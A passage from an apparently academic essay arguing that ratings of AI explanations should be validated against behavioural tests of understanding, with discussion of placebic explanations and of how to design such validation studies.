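These results support a strong argument for measuring behaviour instead of relying on ratings. Explanations are meant to help people understand a system or make better decisions with it, and researchers can test both directly. Ratings can depend on how familiar the subject is or how well people think they have done. Placebic text also takes little effort to write, so a company that chooses its explanations by satisfaction scores has little reason to pay for better ones.

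Among the critics of ratings, Shymanski, Brue and Sen conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on ratings without objective measures, and Buçinca and colleagues want ratings to complement measures of performance. Röber and colleagues went further and replaced trust questionnaires with a behavioural measure, counting how often people let the AI set the price instead of setting it themselves. But people can rely on an AI for bad reasons, as the four who chose the salad after a placebic explanation may have done. Researchers who count reliance as a success therefore have to show that people relied on the AI when it was right.

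The main reply to the argument for dropping ratings is that felt understanding matters in itself, because people act on it. Hein and colleagues recommend knowledge questions to test whether a technology is actually transparent, but they use TechTra to measure perceived transparency because that perception affects people's trust in a product, their satisfaction with it and whether they use it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use AI, similarly argues that self-reports remain useful for subjective constructs such as confidence, but not as proof of proficiency.

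Felt understanding can also affect whether people complain. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses two applicants. One gets a confusing letter, feels something is missing and asks for a review. The other gets a smooth placebic letter, feels everything is clear and gives up. Both would fail a test on the reasons for the refusal, so a test alone couldn't explain why only one asked for a review.

The best reason to keep the ratings is that researchers need them to find people who are wrongly confident. If 40 officers fail the bank's test, those who know they don't understand the AI will probably ask a colleague. The bank has to find the others, and it can't do that from test scores alone.

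### What this requires of a scale

Factor analysis and reliability therefore aren't enough to show that a scale measures understanding. Researchers also need to show that its scores correlate with tests of understanding and are higher for informative explanations than for placebic ones.

When a study correlates felt with tested understanding, people should rate their understanding before they take the test or see any results, so that they can't base the rating on their score. The researcher should calculate the correlation separately for each kind of explanation and allow for random error. If the scale has a reliability of 0.9 and the test 0.5, even perfect agreement between felt and tested understanding would produce a correlation of only 0.67. Using more than one kind of test also helps, since people who predict an AI well can still be wrong about the rule it follows.

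Comparing explanations with placebic ones is a harder test than comparing them with poor explanations, as in the XEQ pilot, or with none, as in the TechTra experiment. A placebic explanation of the same length and style looks about as helpful as an informative one, so a difference in ratings is more likely to come from the content.

A scale can meet one requirement and not the other. The predictability scale by Schuff and colleagues has some evidence for the first, because its scores were related to how well people predicted a system's output, but neither of its two studies tested the second by comparing informative explanations with placebic ones. In the pension study, explanatory power correlated with test errors but didn't clearly distinguish the two kinds of explanation. A rating like that might help a bank find officers who need more training, but the bank shouldn't use it to choose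 between explanations.

A scale meant to measure only felt understanding doesn't have to correlate with a test of understanding, because people who are wrongly confident can still report their confidence accurately. But researchers can't present its scores as evidence that people understood. Similarly, if customers like a placebic letter as much as an informative one, both letters should get the same score on a satisfaction scale.
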